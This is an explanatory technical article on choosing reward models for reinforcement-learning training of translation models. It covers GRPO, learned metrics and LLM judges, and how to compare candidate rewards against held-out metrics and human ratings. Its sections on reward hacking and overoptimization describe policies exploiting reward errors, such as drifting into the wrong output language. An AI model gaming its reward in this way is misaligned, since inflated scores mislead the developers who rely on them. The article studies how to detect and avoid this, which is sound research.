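# Choosing a reward model for translation training by testing each candidate against other metrics and human judgement

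## Translation training with learned rewards

Most new machine translation systems are large language models, which developers usually train for the task in two stages. The model first learns to reproduce existing translations. Then it produces its own translations, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the model being trained the policy, terms borrowed from reinforcement learning. Almost any program that grades translations can supply the reward, from a count of words shared with a reference translation to another large language model, and the choice affects how the policy translates. One way to choose is to train a copy of the same model on each candidate reward, grade every copy's translations with scorers that weren't used in its training, and have people judge the translations too.

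### From reference translations to a score

A translation model takes a source text *x* and assigns a probability P(y | x) to each possible translation *y*. It does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the source and the preceding tokens. Developers first train the model on pairs of source texts and reference translations, adjusting its parameters to make each token of the reference more probable. They call this maximum likelihood training, or supervised fine-tuning when they start from a general-purpose language model.

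Reference translations used to come from human translators, but many now come from other models. For its open translation models, Google sampled 128 translations of each selected source text from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a quality metric, MetricX, to pick the best (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Training on these translations means the metric has shaped the policy before reward training starts.

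*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) starts from two known weaknesses of likelihood training. First, the model always continues from correct reference words during training, but in use it continues from its own words, some of which are wrong. Second, the loss is computed word by word, while people care about whole sentences. A good synonym that isn't in the reference gets no more credit than a mistranslation.

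Their remedy, minimum risk training (MRT), lets the policy produce whole translations and grades those. For each source sentence it samples a set *S* of candidate translations and computes a loss Δ(y, y\*) for each by comparing it with the reference y\*. The loss is simply the metric with its sign reversed, so a high-scoring translation has a low loss. Training then minimises the expected loss, or risk:

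Risk(θ) = Σ Q(y | x) · Δ(y, y\*), summing over every *y* in *S*

Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α, summing over every *y′* in *S*

θ stands for the policy's parameters. Q is the policy's own probability, rescaled to sum to one over the sampled candidates, and α controls how strongly Q is concentrated on the most likely candidates. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83, because the best candidate now has most of the probability.

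Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the procedure never has to differentiate the metric and can use any scorer that returns a number. The sum is computed over a sample of translations because a sentence has too many possible translations to list. Shen and colleagues found that 100 samples per sentence worked well and that larger samples brought no significant gain.

### Group relative policy optimisation

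Much recent work replaces MRT with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical problem solving in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy samples a group of G translations of the same source, the reward scores them as r₁ to r_G, and each translation receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of every token in a translation with a positive advantage and lowers it in a translation with a negative one. Suppose the policy produces four English versions of the German sentence "Der Vertrag läuft Ende März aus", and their rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, have a mean of 75. The squared distances from the mean are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, so the standard deviation is 5.

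| Translation | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract expires at the end of March. | 82 | +7 | +1.4 |
| The contract runs out at the end of March. | 76 | +1 | +0.2 |
| The contract ends in late March. | 74 | −1 | −0.2 |
| The contract runs until the end of May. | 68 | −7 | −1.4 |

The formula removes the general level of the scores, so adding 20 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. It also removes the spread. Rewards of 75.7, 75.1, 74.9 and 74.3 would give exactly the advantages in the table, so gaps of a fraction of a point, which may be only noise, push the policy as hard as wide ones. The order of the scores matters most. If the reward had scored the version with the wrong month highest, training would have taught the policy to get the month wrong.

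If all four translations of a sentence get the same score, such as 95, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that sentence. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observed that language models grading translations one at a time often gave the same top score to candidates of plainly different quality.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go. The full objective, as *Translation with Thought* (2026) applies it to translation, is

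average over the group of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where ρ_i is the probability that the updated policy gives to translation *i*, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled it. The clipping means that once a good translation has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing in that round. The last term is a penalty, with weight β, on the distance between the policy and the model it started from. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question and a β of 0.04. A small β allows the policy to travel far in search of reward, and a large one keeps it close to translations it would have produced anyway.

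### What can serve as a reward

Most learned rewards are based, directly or indirectly, on errors marked by people. The standard scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators highlight each error in a translation and label its category, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. The score is a weighted count of the errors, usually 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Lower scores are better. Raters differ in skill, training and leniency, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) points out, so the ratings are noisy.

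The table lists the main kinds of reward.

| Kind of reward | What it takes as input | What it learned from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical metric (BLEU, chrF) | Translation and reference | Nothing; it is a formula | Degree of overlap |
| Reference-based neural metric (COMET, BLEURT, MetricX) | Translation and reference, often the source too | Human ratings | One number |
| Quality estimation (QE) model (CometKiwi, MetricX without a reference) | Source and translation | Human ratings | One number |
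| Preference classifier | Source and translation | Pairs in which one translation is marked as better | One number, meaningful only against another |
| LLM judge, one translation at a time | Instructions, source, translation, sometimes a reference | General text, sometimes ratings as well | A score, often with a list of errors |
| LLM judge, whole group | Instructions, source and all the candidates | General text, often with training in ranking | A ranking and a score for each candidate |

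BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, and chrF does the same with characters. Both are quick to compute and easy to interpret, but neither measures meaning. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) note in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* that shuffling the matching phrases into an odd order therefore barely changes the BLEU score, and that where the wording departs from the reference, BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless paraphrase from an error that reverses the sense.

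Neural metrics are meant to fix this by learning from ratings. BLEURT, for example, starts from BERT, an earlier language model. Its developers first trained it on synthetic data to predict other automatic scores, including BLEU, and then on human scores that WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, had collected from 2017 to 2019. It outputs a single number with no fixed range. MetricX instead uses the MQM scale, from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, so developers have to reverse its scores before using them as a reward. Differences of scale hardly matter to GRPO with a single reward, for the reason given above, but they matter when developers add several rewards together. For *TranslateGemma*, Google doubled the chrF scores to bring them roughly level with the other rewards.

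A QE model scores translations without references, so the policy can train on plain untranslated text. A reference-based reward needs a reference for every training sentence, and bad references distort it, as *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges. *Mending the Holes* (2026) uses GRPO to train a policy on untranslated text alone, in several languages. Because the QE score isn't based on comparison with a correct translation, *Mending the Holes* supplements it with checks on the language of the output and on how its words align with those of the source.

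Preference classifiers learn from comparisons. The usual Bradley–Terry loss trains the classifier so that the probability of preferring translation *a* to translation *b* equals

1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

If two translations have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a gap of one gives the higher-scored translation a chance of about 73%. The formula uses only the gap, so a score of 2.3 has no meaning on its own. This suits GRPO, which uses only score differences within a group. The comparisons can also come from a language model. Yang and colleagues trained their classifier on preferences derived from Gemini 2.5 Pro's annotations, so it can at best reproduce that model's preferences.

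An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade translations. The best-known prompts, GEMBA and its error-marking variant GEMBA-MQM, date from 2023 and can work without references. Tencent's TransRubric, released with *Hy-MT3* (2026), has the judge check a translation against a rubric, note the type and severity of each problem, and then give a score from 0 to 100. Some judges are also trained on ratings. Google's AutoMQM model was trained on MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023, and because it marks specific spans of text, it can penalise only the faulty words. LLM judges also have their own biases. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) lists a preference for candidates in certain positions or for output from the judge itself or related models, and scores that change with the wording of the prompt.

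A judge also needs to know the languages it grades well. Cohere used a judge as the reward in the fourth of five training steps for its current translation model. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that this step made translations more faithful to the source but lowered quality in a few languages with little training data, where the judge was weak, and that Cohere added a short fifth step to fix this.

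Judging a whole group of translations at once is one way to address the ties described earlier. The group judge of Yang and colleagues receives the source and all the candidates together, writes out a comparison, ranks the candidates and gives them scores that follow the ranking. An error that looks plausible in isolation is easier to spot next to a version without it. Yang and colleagues concede that the best of a bad group still receives a high score. This matters somewhat less under GRPO, which subtracts the group mean and so gives the best of a bad group a positive advantage whichever reward supplied the scores. Speed is a more practical concern, because training needs a score for every translation the policy samples, and a judge that writes out its reasoning takes much longer than a metric that computes its score in a single pass.

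People distinguish "metrics" from "reward models" largely out of habit. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that both score the quality of generated text, and that the people who build them seldom read each other's work. Fewer than a tenth of the citations he counted crossed from one field to the other.

### Two decades of training on metrics

Researchers have tuned translation systems to automatic scores for nearly as long as those scores have existed. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues presented *BLEU* in 2002 as an "automated understudy to skilled human judges", for use when human evaluation would take too long. Systems of that period ranked translations by a weighted sum of component scores, and *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to set the weights so that the system did well on a chosen metric.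 *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Thayer and Uszkoreit, 2008) explains that the procedure calculates exactly how the error on a set of candidate translations changes as each weight changes, then picks the best values. In 2015, Shen and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with minimum risk training (MRT), which adjusts all the parameters rather than only the weights of the sum, and used BLEU as their default target.

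Gains in BLEU often did not mean better translations, and from about 2021 researchers turned to learned metrics. Shu and colleagues trained on BLEURT and asked whether the policy would improve or only learn to score well with meaningless text. BLEURT scores rose and BLEU fell, but human raters found the translations more complete and accurate. Ramos and colleagues trained on COMET and its reference-free version, COMET-QE, in 2024. Researchers began using LLM judges as rewards in 2025, when SSR-Zero had the policy grade its own translations alongside COMET. By 2026 developers were combining different types of reward. *TranslateGemma* uses MetricX without references, AutoMQM, chrF, an LLM judge of naturalness and a general-purpose reward model.

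### The selection problem

Each of these rewards is a proxy for whether a competent reader would find the translation accurate and natural. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gehrmann gives as the rule that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking doesn't require intent, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores above the group average, including any error that happens to score well.

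The usual evidence for a reward does not rule this out. Researchers check a metric by collecting translations from existing systems, having people rate them, and computing how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings. WMT (2026) ranks metrics this way every year, for both single passages and whole systems, and currently uses ratings in which people mark errors. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 results and adds Tencent's own judge. The four best metrics in that comparison score between 0.826 and 0.832 when agreement is averaged across the two levels, which gives a developer almost no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

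Test results also have limited relevance to training because the test set contains output from ordinary systems, which may never expose a serious blind spot in a reward. Hardly any existing system answers in English when asked for Chinese, so if a scorer fails to penalise the wrong language, its test score barely suffers. During training, the policy keeps moving towards whatever scores well, so its output looks less and less like the translations used to check the reward. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem. Their preference classifier put 66.49% of pairs in the right order on human-rated English-to-Chinese translations, the same as the QE model CometKiwi-XXL, yet a policy trained on the classifier drifted into writing English when it should have written other languages. To tell such rewards apart, a developer needs evidence from the translations that training on each of them produces.

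## How the comparison works and what it can prove

Researchers began gathering this kind of evidence before neural networks became the main approach to translation. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (2010), Cer, Manning and Jurafsky tuned Chinese–English and Arabic–English systems to as many as 14 versions of BLEU, METEOR, TER and similar metrics. They then scored every tuned system with all of the metrics and asked people which translations they preferred. Tuning adjusted only 14 or 16 weights, while a current policy has billions, but a comparison of rewards still follows much the same plan.

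### The procedure

1. Choose one starting model, one set of source texts, one training method with fixed settings, and one compute budget. The runs differ only in their reward.
2. Train a policy on each reward, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Save checkpoints throughout, and compare policies at the same optimisation pressure.
4. Score the starting model and every policy with every metric, and enter each policy's gain over the starting model in a reward-by-metric table.
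5. Pick a few finalists on their held-out scores, and have people rate their translations beside the starting model's.
6. Score the winner once on a test set, and with a metric, that played no part in any earlier choice.

Training with equal compute can put unequal pressure on the candidate rewards. With a slow LLM judge, the policy gets fewer updates in the same number of GPU hours. With a judge that often gives tied scores, the policy may move less from the starting model even after the same number of updates. Either judge can look safe because training has put little pressure on it. The developer can avoid this by comparing policies at the same distance from the starting model, and can report the compute used for each reward separately.

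Repeating the training shows how much of a difference in scores could be due to chance. Cer and colleagues trained five Chinese–English systems on each of eight metrics. The BLEU scores of the systems tuned to BLEU had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, compared with 2.53 points for those tuned to TERp, which counts the edits that would turn a translation into the reference. A single TERp run is therefore weak evidence of how well TERp works as a training target. This variation also weakens one of the paper's examples, in which a system tuned to a three-word version of BLEU beat the system tuned to ordinary four-word BLEU by about 0.7 points on ordinary BLEU. Chance could easily explain that lead, because the gap between two such runs has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 points.

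Larger patterns survive the noise. These are three of the Chinese–English systems:

| Tuned to | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 76.75 | 43.29 |
| TER | 28.81 | 71.33 | 38.65 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 84.74 | 44.68 |

On each metric, the system tuned to it scores best. The diagonal of the table therefore shows that tuning worked, but gives no reason to prefer one metric to another. The other cells are more useful because they show how each system scores on metrics it was not tuned to. TER, for instance, was far worse after tuning to METEOR than after tuning to BLEU. In the full tables, the scores fall into blocks because systems do best on metrics of the same type as the one they were tuned to. A good score in such a block does not necessarily reflect better translation.

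### What a cell contains

Metrics use different scales, so the developer first puts the gains in a common unit, for example by dividing each by the standard deviation of that metric's scores on the starting model's translations. A simple model then splits each gain into parts:

measured gain = true quality gain + family error + own error

A cell contains the family error whenever the scoring metric belongs to the same family as the reward used in training, and the reward's own error only when the metric is that reward itself. Real cells also contain random noise, discussed below.

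Both errors tend to be positive, because training favours whatever the reward overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the reward equals quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The expected quality of an output with a given reward is then

mean quality + (reward − mean reward) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

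If quality and noise vary equally, each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality and half a point of error.

In this invented example, metrics A and B belong to one family and C is unrelated to them. Training on A improves true quality by 0.2 and adds an error of 0.5 shared with B and an error of 0.6 specific to A. Training on C improves true quality by 0.4 and adds an error of 0.5 specific to C.

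| Trained on | Gain on A | Gain on B | Gain on C | True quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 |

The developer sees only the first three columns of numbers. If we leave out each policy's own reward, the policy trained on A averages (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45 and the policy trained on C averages 0.40. A developer who chose by this held-out average would pick A, although training on C produced twice the improvement.

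Treating each family as a single metric corrects the choice. B is then no longer held out for the policy trained on A, so only that policy's gain of 0.2 on C counts. The policy trained on C keeps its gain of 0.4 on the A–B family and wins. Giving the families equal weight is not enough, because if B still represents its family in the score of the policy trained on A, that policy averages 0.45 as before.

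The drawback of this correction is that different metrics now score the two policies. A metric D from a third family, which supplied none of the candidate rewards, could score both and would give 0.2 and 0.4. This is a good reason to keep at least one family of metrics out of training.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls such distortions metric interference. Interference is direct when a metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect when the metric shapes the model's weights through training data or tuning. The usual fix is to evaluate with another metric, but the paper reports that interference also affects metrics correlated with the first. Using many evaluation metrics can therefore provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for example, the researchers used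 CometKiwi only to select translations and evaluated them with BLEU, chrF++, Remedy, MetricX and XCOMET. XCOMET comes from the same COMET line as CometKiwi, so gains on it are weaker evidence than gains on MetricX. The researchers also collected human ratings for English–Japanese.

If a metric helped choose the starting model's training data, as MetricX did for TranslateGemma, the starting model's score on that metric may already be inflated. Using gains instead of raw scores also removes the inflation that the policy inherited, because a gain is the policy's score minus the starting model's.

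### Errors that every metric shares

Grouping metrics into families doesn't help detect an error they all share. Suppose A, B and C all overrate translations that smooth over an ambiguity in the source, and training on C makes the policy do this more often. The policy's true quality gain might be only 0.1, with the shared error adding 0.3 on every metric. Its measured gains would still be 0.4 on A and B and 0.9 on C. The developer would see the same table and choose C, even though A would now be the better reward.

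More test sentences, seeds or metrics with the same weakness cannot separate the quality gain from the shared error, because each cell contains only their sum. Separating them requires a grader that doesn't share the error. Human raters can do this if they can notice the problem, which here means they must read the source. Gao and colleagues mention a similar gap between people's labels and their intentions, since a labeller may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

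The human judgements that Cer and colleagues collected show how misleading a table of automatic scores can be. Earlier studies had found that TERp agreed with people better than BLEU did. On the Chinese test, however, people preferred the BLEU-tuned system to the TERp-tuned one in 57.5% of comparisons. Rebalancing METEOR to give precision and recall equal weight greatly changed the automatic scores, yet people often saw little difference between the resulting translations. These were phrase-based systems from 2010, so the ranking of metrics is out of date. The finding that better agreement with people did not guarantee better training still matters when choosing a reward.

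### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even if the metrics are unbiased, the reward with the highest score has probably benefited from luck. Suppose six rewards are equally good and each measured gain contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of six standard normal draws averages 1.27, so the apparent winner will on average look about 0.5 × 1.27 = 0.63 better than it is. This overestimate would be 0.28 with two candidates and 0.93 with twenty. Picking the best checkpoint of each run increases it further, but by less than adding the same number of independent candidates would, because checkpoints from one run share much of their noise.

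When the rewards' true gains differ, part of the winner's lead is real. The formula for quality and noise also applies here, with rewards in place of outputs. If the true gains and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5, a reward that scores 1.0 above the average probably has a true gain about 0.5 above the average.

Training with more seeds reduces the problem. If the noise comes entirely from training, averaging four runs halves its standard deviation and lowers the expected excess among six rewards from 0.63 to 0.32. A fresh test set removes luck from the choice of sentences but not luck in training, because a policy from a lucky run keeps its advantage on any test set. That is fine for a developer who plans to release that policy, but one who wants to use the winning reward in a new, larger run has to train again with fresh seeds to find out whether the reward caused the advantage.

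The final metric and test set can provide an independent check only once. If the winner disappoints and the developer goes back for the runner-up, that metric and test set have become part of the selection. Human comparisons can have the same problem when many are run. Cer and colleagues report 25 pairwise preference tests, of which three are significant at the 5% level, but about one would be expected by chance if people had no preferences. Only the strongest result, a 62% preference for BLEU over a version of METEOR on Arabic, remains significant after a standard correction for 25 tests.

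### Optimisation pressure

All these calculations concern policies at one stage of training. Researchers usually measure how far training has pushed a policy by the distance that GRPO penalises, the KL divergence from the starting model, written K or KL. To estimate it, the developer samples translations from the policy and averages the logarithm of

(probability under the policy) / (probability under the starting model)

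At a KL of 3, the policy's translations are typically about 20 times as likely as they were before training, since e³ ≈ 20.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as this distance grows. They needed more judgements than people could affordably supply, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. Its preferences between pairs of responses to general instructions became training data for smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against each small model and checked the results with the large one. The large model's "gold" score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, with d = √KL, the gold score followed

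gold gain = d · (α − β · log d)

They also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With this method, the gold gain followed d · (α − β · d). They chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000.

α governs the early gain and β the later loss. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was almost the same for reward models of every size, whereas β was lower for larger ones. At a KL of 1, log d is zero and the gain equals α whatever the value of β. Two rewards can therefore be level at that point and differ greatly later, as in this invented example with α = 1:

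| KL | d | Gain when β = 0.5 | Gain when β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 | 2.34 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 | 3.01 |

The first reward's gain peaks at a KL of about 7, and the second's at about 106. A developer who compared them at a KL of 1 would measure the same gain from both.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward cannot explain the fall, because it only slows the growth of quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs moving outside the range the reward was trained on. A reward may, for instance, score longer answers higher even after extra length has stopped improving them. In the error model, the family and own errors can grow faster than quality, so a cell measured early in training is a poor predictor of the same cell's value later.

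Their experiments also bear on how to match optimisation pressure between runs. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so KL is a fair measure of pressure only between runs that use the same method. A KL penalty acted like stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may be sensitive to training settings. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, which gives some support to comparing rewards on a smaller copy of the model, although two sizes are limited evidence.

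Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run of length d into k stages, with a new reward model at each, adds β · d · log k to the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances sum to d. In the last row of the table, a single retraining halfway would turn the loss of 0.32 into a gain of about 2.45. A comparison of frozen reward models may therefore underestimate the gain for a developer who keeps updating them.

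*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The test used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall that both formulas describe.

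The safe distance also depends on how much the reward has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward trained on M pairwise comparisons and prove, for a simplified model in which the true scores of responses are normally distributed, that

true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. K appears in the formula because a policy close to its starting model cannot have improved much. The other term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. As in the selection effect, the best of *n* normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more optimization pressure cannot raise this ceiling, and the policy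 risks exploiting the reward's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest trained reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain and log M explained 99.0%, so that test could not distinguish the two. Tests with larger reward models favoured the square root. Either way, the gain grows slowly with more data: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, and the formula has not yet been tested on trained policies.

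Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that optimisation systematically drives a policy towards changes its evaluator cannot detect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample. If a reward equals true quality plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is perfect, so choosing by that reward does no harm. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection at inference time, in which quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the outset, or fall and then recover. Early results alone don't show which of these will happen, so if the final run is to reach a KL of 30, the comparison has to go at least that far.

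### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A reward that stayed safe however hard it was optimized would remove the need for this testing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a reward can exist in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the functions rank at least one pair of those policies in opposite orders. If one function is true quality and the other is the proxy, this means some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers quality. Ties don't count as disagreement. A reward is trivial if it gives all the policies the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order.

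Their first theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. The result applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. Two non-trivial rewards are then unhackable only if they are equivalent, so a useful proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as true quality does. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets contain open sets too.

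*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof of the result that makes the reason easier to see. At each policy, every reward has a direction of steepest improvement. If the directions for the proxy and true quality differ at any policy where both exist, some small change to that policy improves one and worsens the other. Because the set of policies is open, a small enough change stays within it.

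A proxy reward can more easily be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preference between two combinations. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner prefers.

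Their second theorem states that, for any finite set of policies, every reward has a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. They required only that at least two policies visit states and take actions with different frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition by requiring that the policies' frequencies, plotted as points, do not all lie on one line. The original condition fails when there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, because a proxy can only keep that ranking, reverse it or tie the two, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial respectively.

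In translation, the state is the source text plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. If length is limited, there are finitely many states and actions. The first theorem would then apply if training could set the probability of every token after every possible beginning independently, but a real network has far too few parameters to do this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single source sentence has 10 billion possible two-token beginnings, and the number multiplies with each further token. The set of policies such a network can represent therefore contains no open set, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a given metric is hackable on it. Skalse and colleagues show that a metric may be hackable or unhackable on infinite sets of this kind.

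The finalists in a comparison form a finite set. If human ratings and a metric never rank any two of six finalists in opposite orders, the metric is unhackable on those six, as far as the ratings can be trusted. The result doesn't cover the new policy that another training update would produce.

A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. The definition counts a reward as hackable even if it reverses the true ranking of two policies by a minute amount, and training may never find those policies. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and recommend using learned rewards in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deployment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with true quality under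 a reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises the proxy is truly worse than the reference. If the starting model is the reference, human ratings can show whether a finalist is worse than it, but not whether the policy that maximises the reward would be, because training has probably stopped well short of that policy.

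## Testing rewards on human-rated translations before training

Training a policy on every candidate reward takes a lot of compute. It takes less to check how often each candidate ranks human-rated translations, such as those from WMT, in the same order as the raters did.

### Ranking translations and ranking systems

The usual measure is pairwise ranking accuracy. Take a source text with G translations, where q_i is the human score of translation *i* and r_i is the score from the candidate reward. Then

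accuracy = number of pairs in which r_i − r_j and q_i − q_j have the same sign / number of pairs, G(G − 1)/2

Under strict pairwise accuracy, a tie is correct only if the raters tied too. Suppose raters give three translations 90, 80 and 80. A metric that scores them 0.91, 0.84 and 0.83 gets two of the three pairs right, because it separates the two translations that the raters thought equal. An LLM judge that gives all three 95 gets only that one pair right. Reversing a pair lowers the accuracy as much as wrongly tying it, but under GRPO a reversed pair pushes the policy the wrong way, while a tie only fails to separate the two translations.

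The same test can compare whole translation systems by averaging each system's scores over many texts, which is much easier than comparing single translations. Suppose every translation from system A is one point better than system B's, and a metric measures each difference with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 points. For a single sentence, the metric scores the better translation higher about 54% of the time. When its scores are averaged over 1,000 sentences, it scores the better system higher more than 99.9% of the time.

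GRPO compares translations of the same source, so a reward's accuracy on single passages, called segments, is the more relevant figure. But two rewards with the same segment accuracy can differ greatly in how consistent their mistakes are. Random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of training sentences, whereas a consistent preference for some kind of error keeps pushing the policy in one direction.

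### Ranking candidates for GRPO

Yang and colleagues ran this test in 2026 on rewards that they later used in training. They took rated outputs from WMT 2020 for Chinese–English and from WMT 2022 for four language directions, and grouped two to four translations of each source. Randomly chosen outputs often had nearly equal human scores, so they put the best-rated and worst-rated translations in each group. These groups are probably easier to rank than several samples from one policy.

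The researchers also built a challenge set from 396 Chinese and English texts containing idioms, slang and specialist terms. For each text, they sampled four machine translations, kept the one with the highest BLEURT score, and paired it with an expert's reference translation. This set has no human ratings. Instead, they assumed that the reference was always better, so a reward is marked wrong whenever it scores the machine translation higher, even if the machine translation is better.

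The table gives strict ranking accuracy in per cent. The three trained models all start from Qwen2.5-7B and learned from Gemini-2.5-Pro's annotations.

| Scorer | Mean of the five human-rated sets | Challenge set | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 39.1 | 44.7 | 40.0 |
| Trained judge, one translation at a time | 50.6 | 38.4 | 48.6 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 62.8 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Preference classifier | 62.8 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
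| Trained group judge | 62.5 | 73.9 | 64.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one translation at a time | 57.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, whole group | 66.4 | 88.9 | 70.1 |

On the human ratings, the QE metric, the classifier and the trained group judge score within half a point of one another. The group judge leads in the last column only because of the challenge set, where the right answers are assumed. Its 15-point lead over the classifier there is too large to be chance, but it may have more than one cause. The researchers had added a human reference to about half of the groups in the training data, so the judge could have learned to recognise human references. However, the classifier was trained on the same data and gained much less from it.

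The large general models did better when they scored the candidate translations together. DeepSeek-R1 improved even more than Gemini, from 51.7% to 67.7%. For example, a Chinese restaurant notice announces a "seven-five" discount, which means customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave full marks to both "25% off" and "75% off" when it scored them separately, but gave the incorrect "75% off" only 1 out of 10 when it scored them side by side.

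Ties account for some of the difference. When Gemini scored one translation at a time, it gave the maximum score to 28–64% of candidates, depending on the dataset. When it scored whole groups, the range was 22–40%. A developer choosing a reward for GRPO would want to know how many of a judge's mistakes were ties and how many were reversals, but the accuracy figures don't show this.

Yang and colleagues also tried MT-Ranker and COMET-poly, two metrics that take a rival translation into account but don't produce written reasoning. Both reached about 66% on the challenge set, well above CometKiwi-XXL, but only 54% and 51% respectively on the human-rated sets. The choice of test set can therefore reverse the candidates' ranking.

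### Specialised metrics and general reward models

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for general-purpose multilingual reward models, includes translation among its tasks. It uses translations from WMT 2020 and 2021, five for each source, that people had rated from 1 to 6. Each easy pair consists of the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the five. Each hard pair consists of two of the remaining three, with ratings that are similar but at least half a point apart. There are 100 hard pairs for each language direction.

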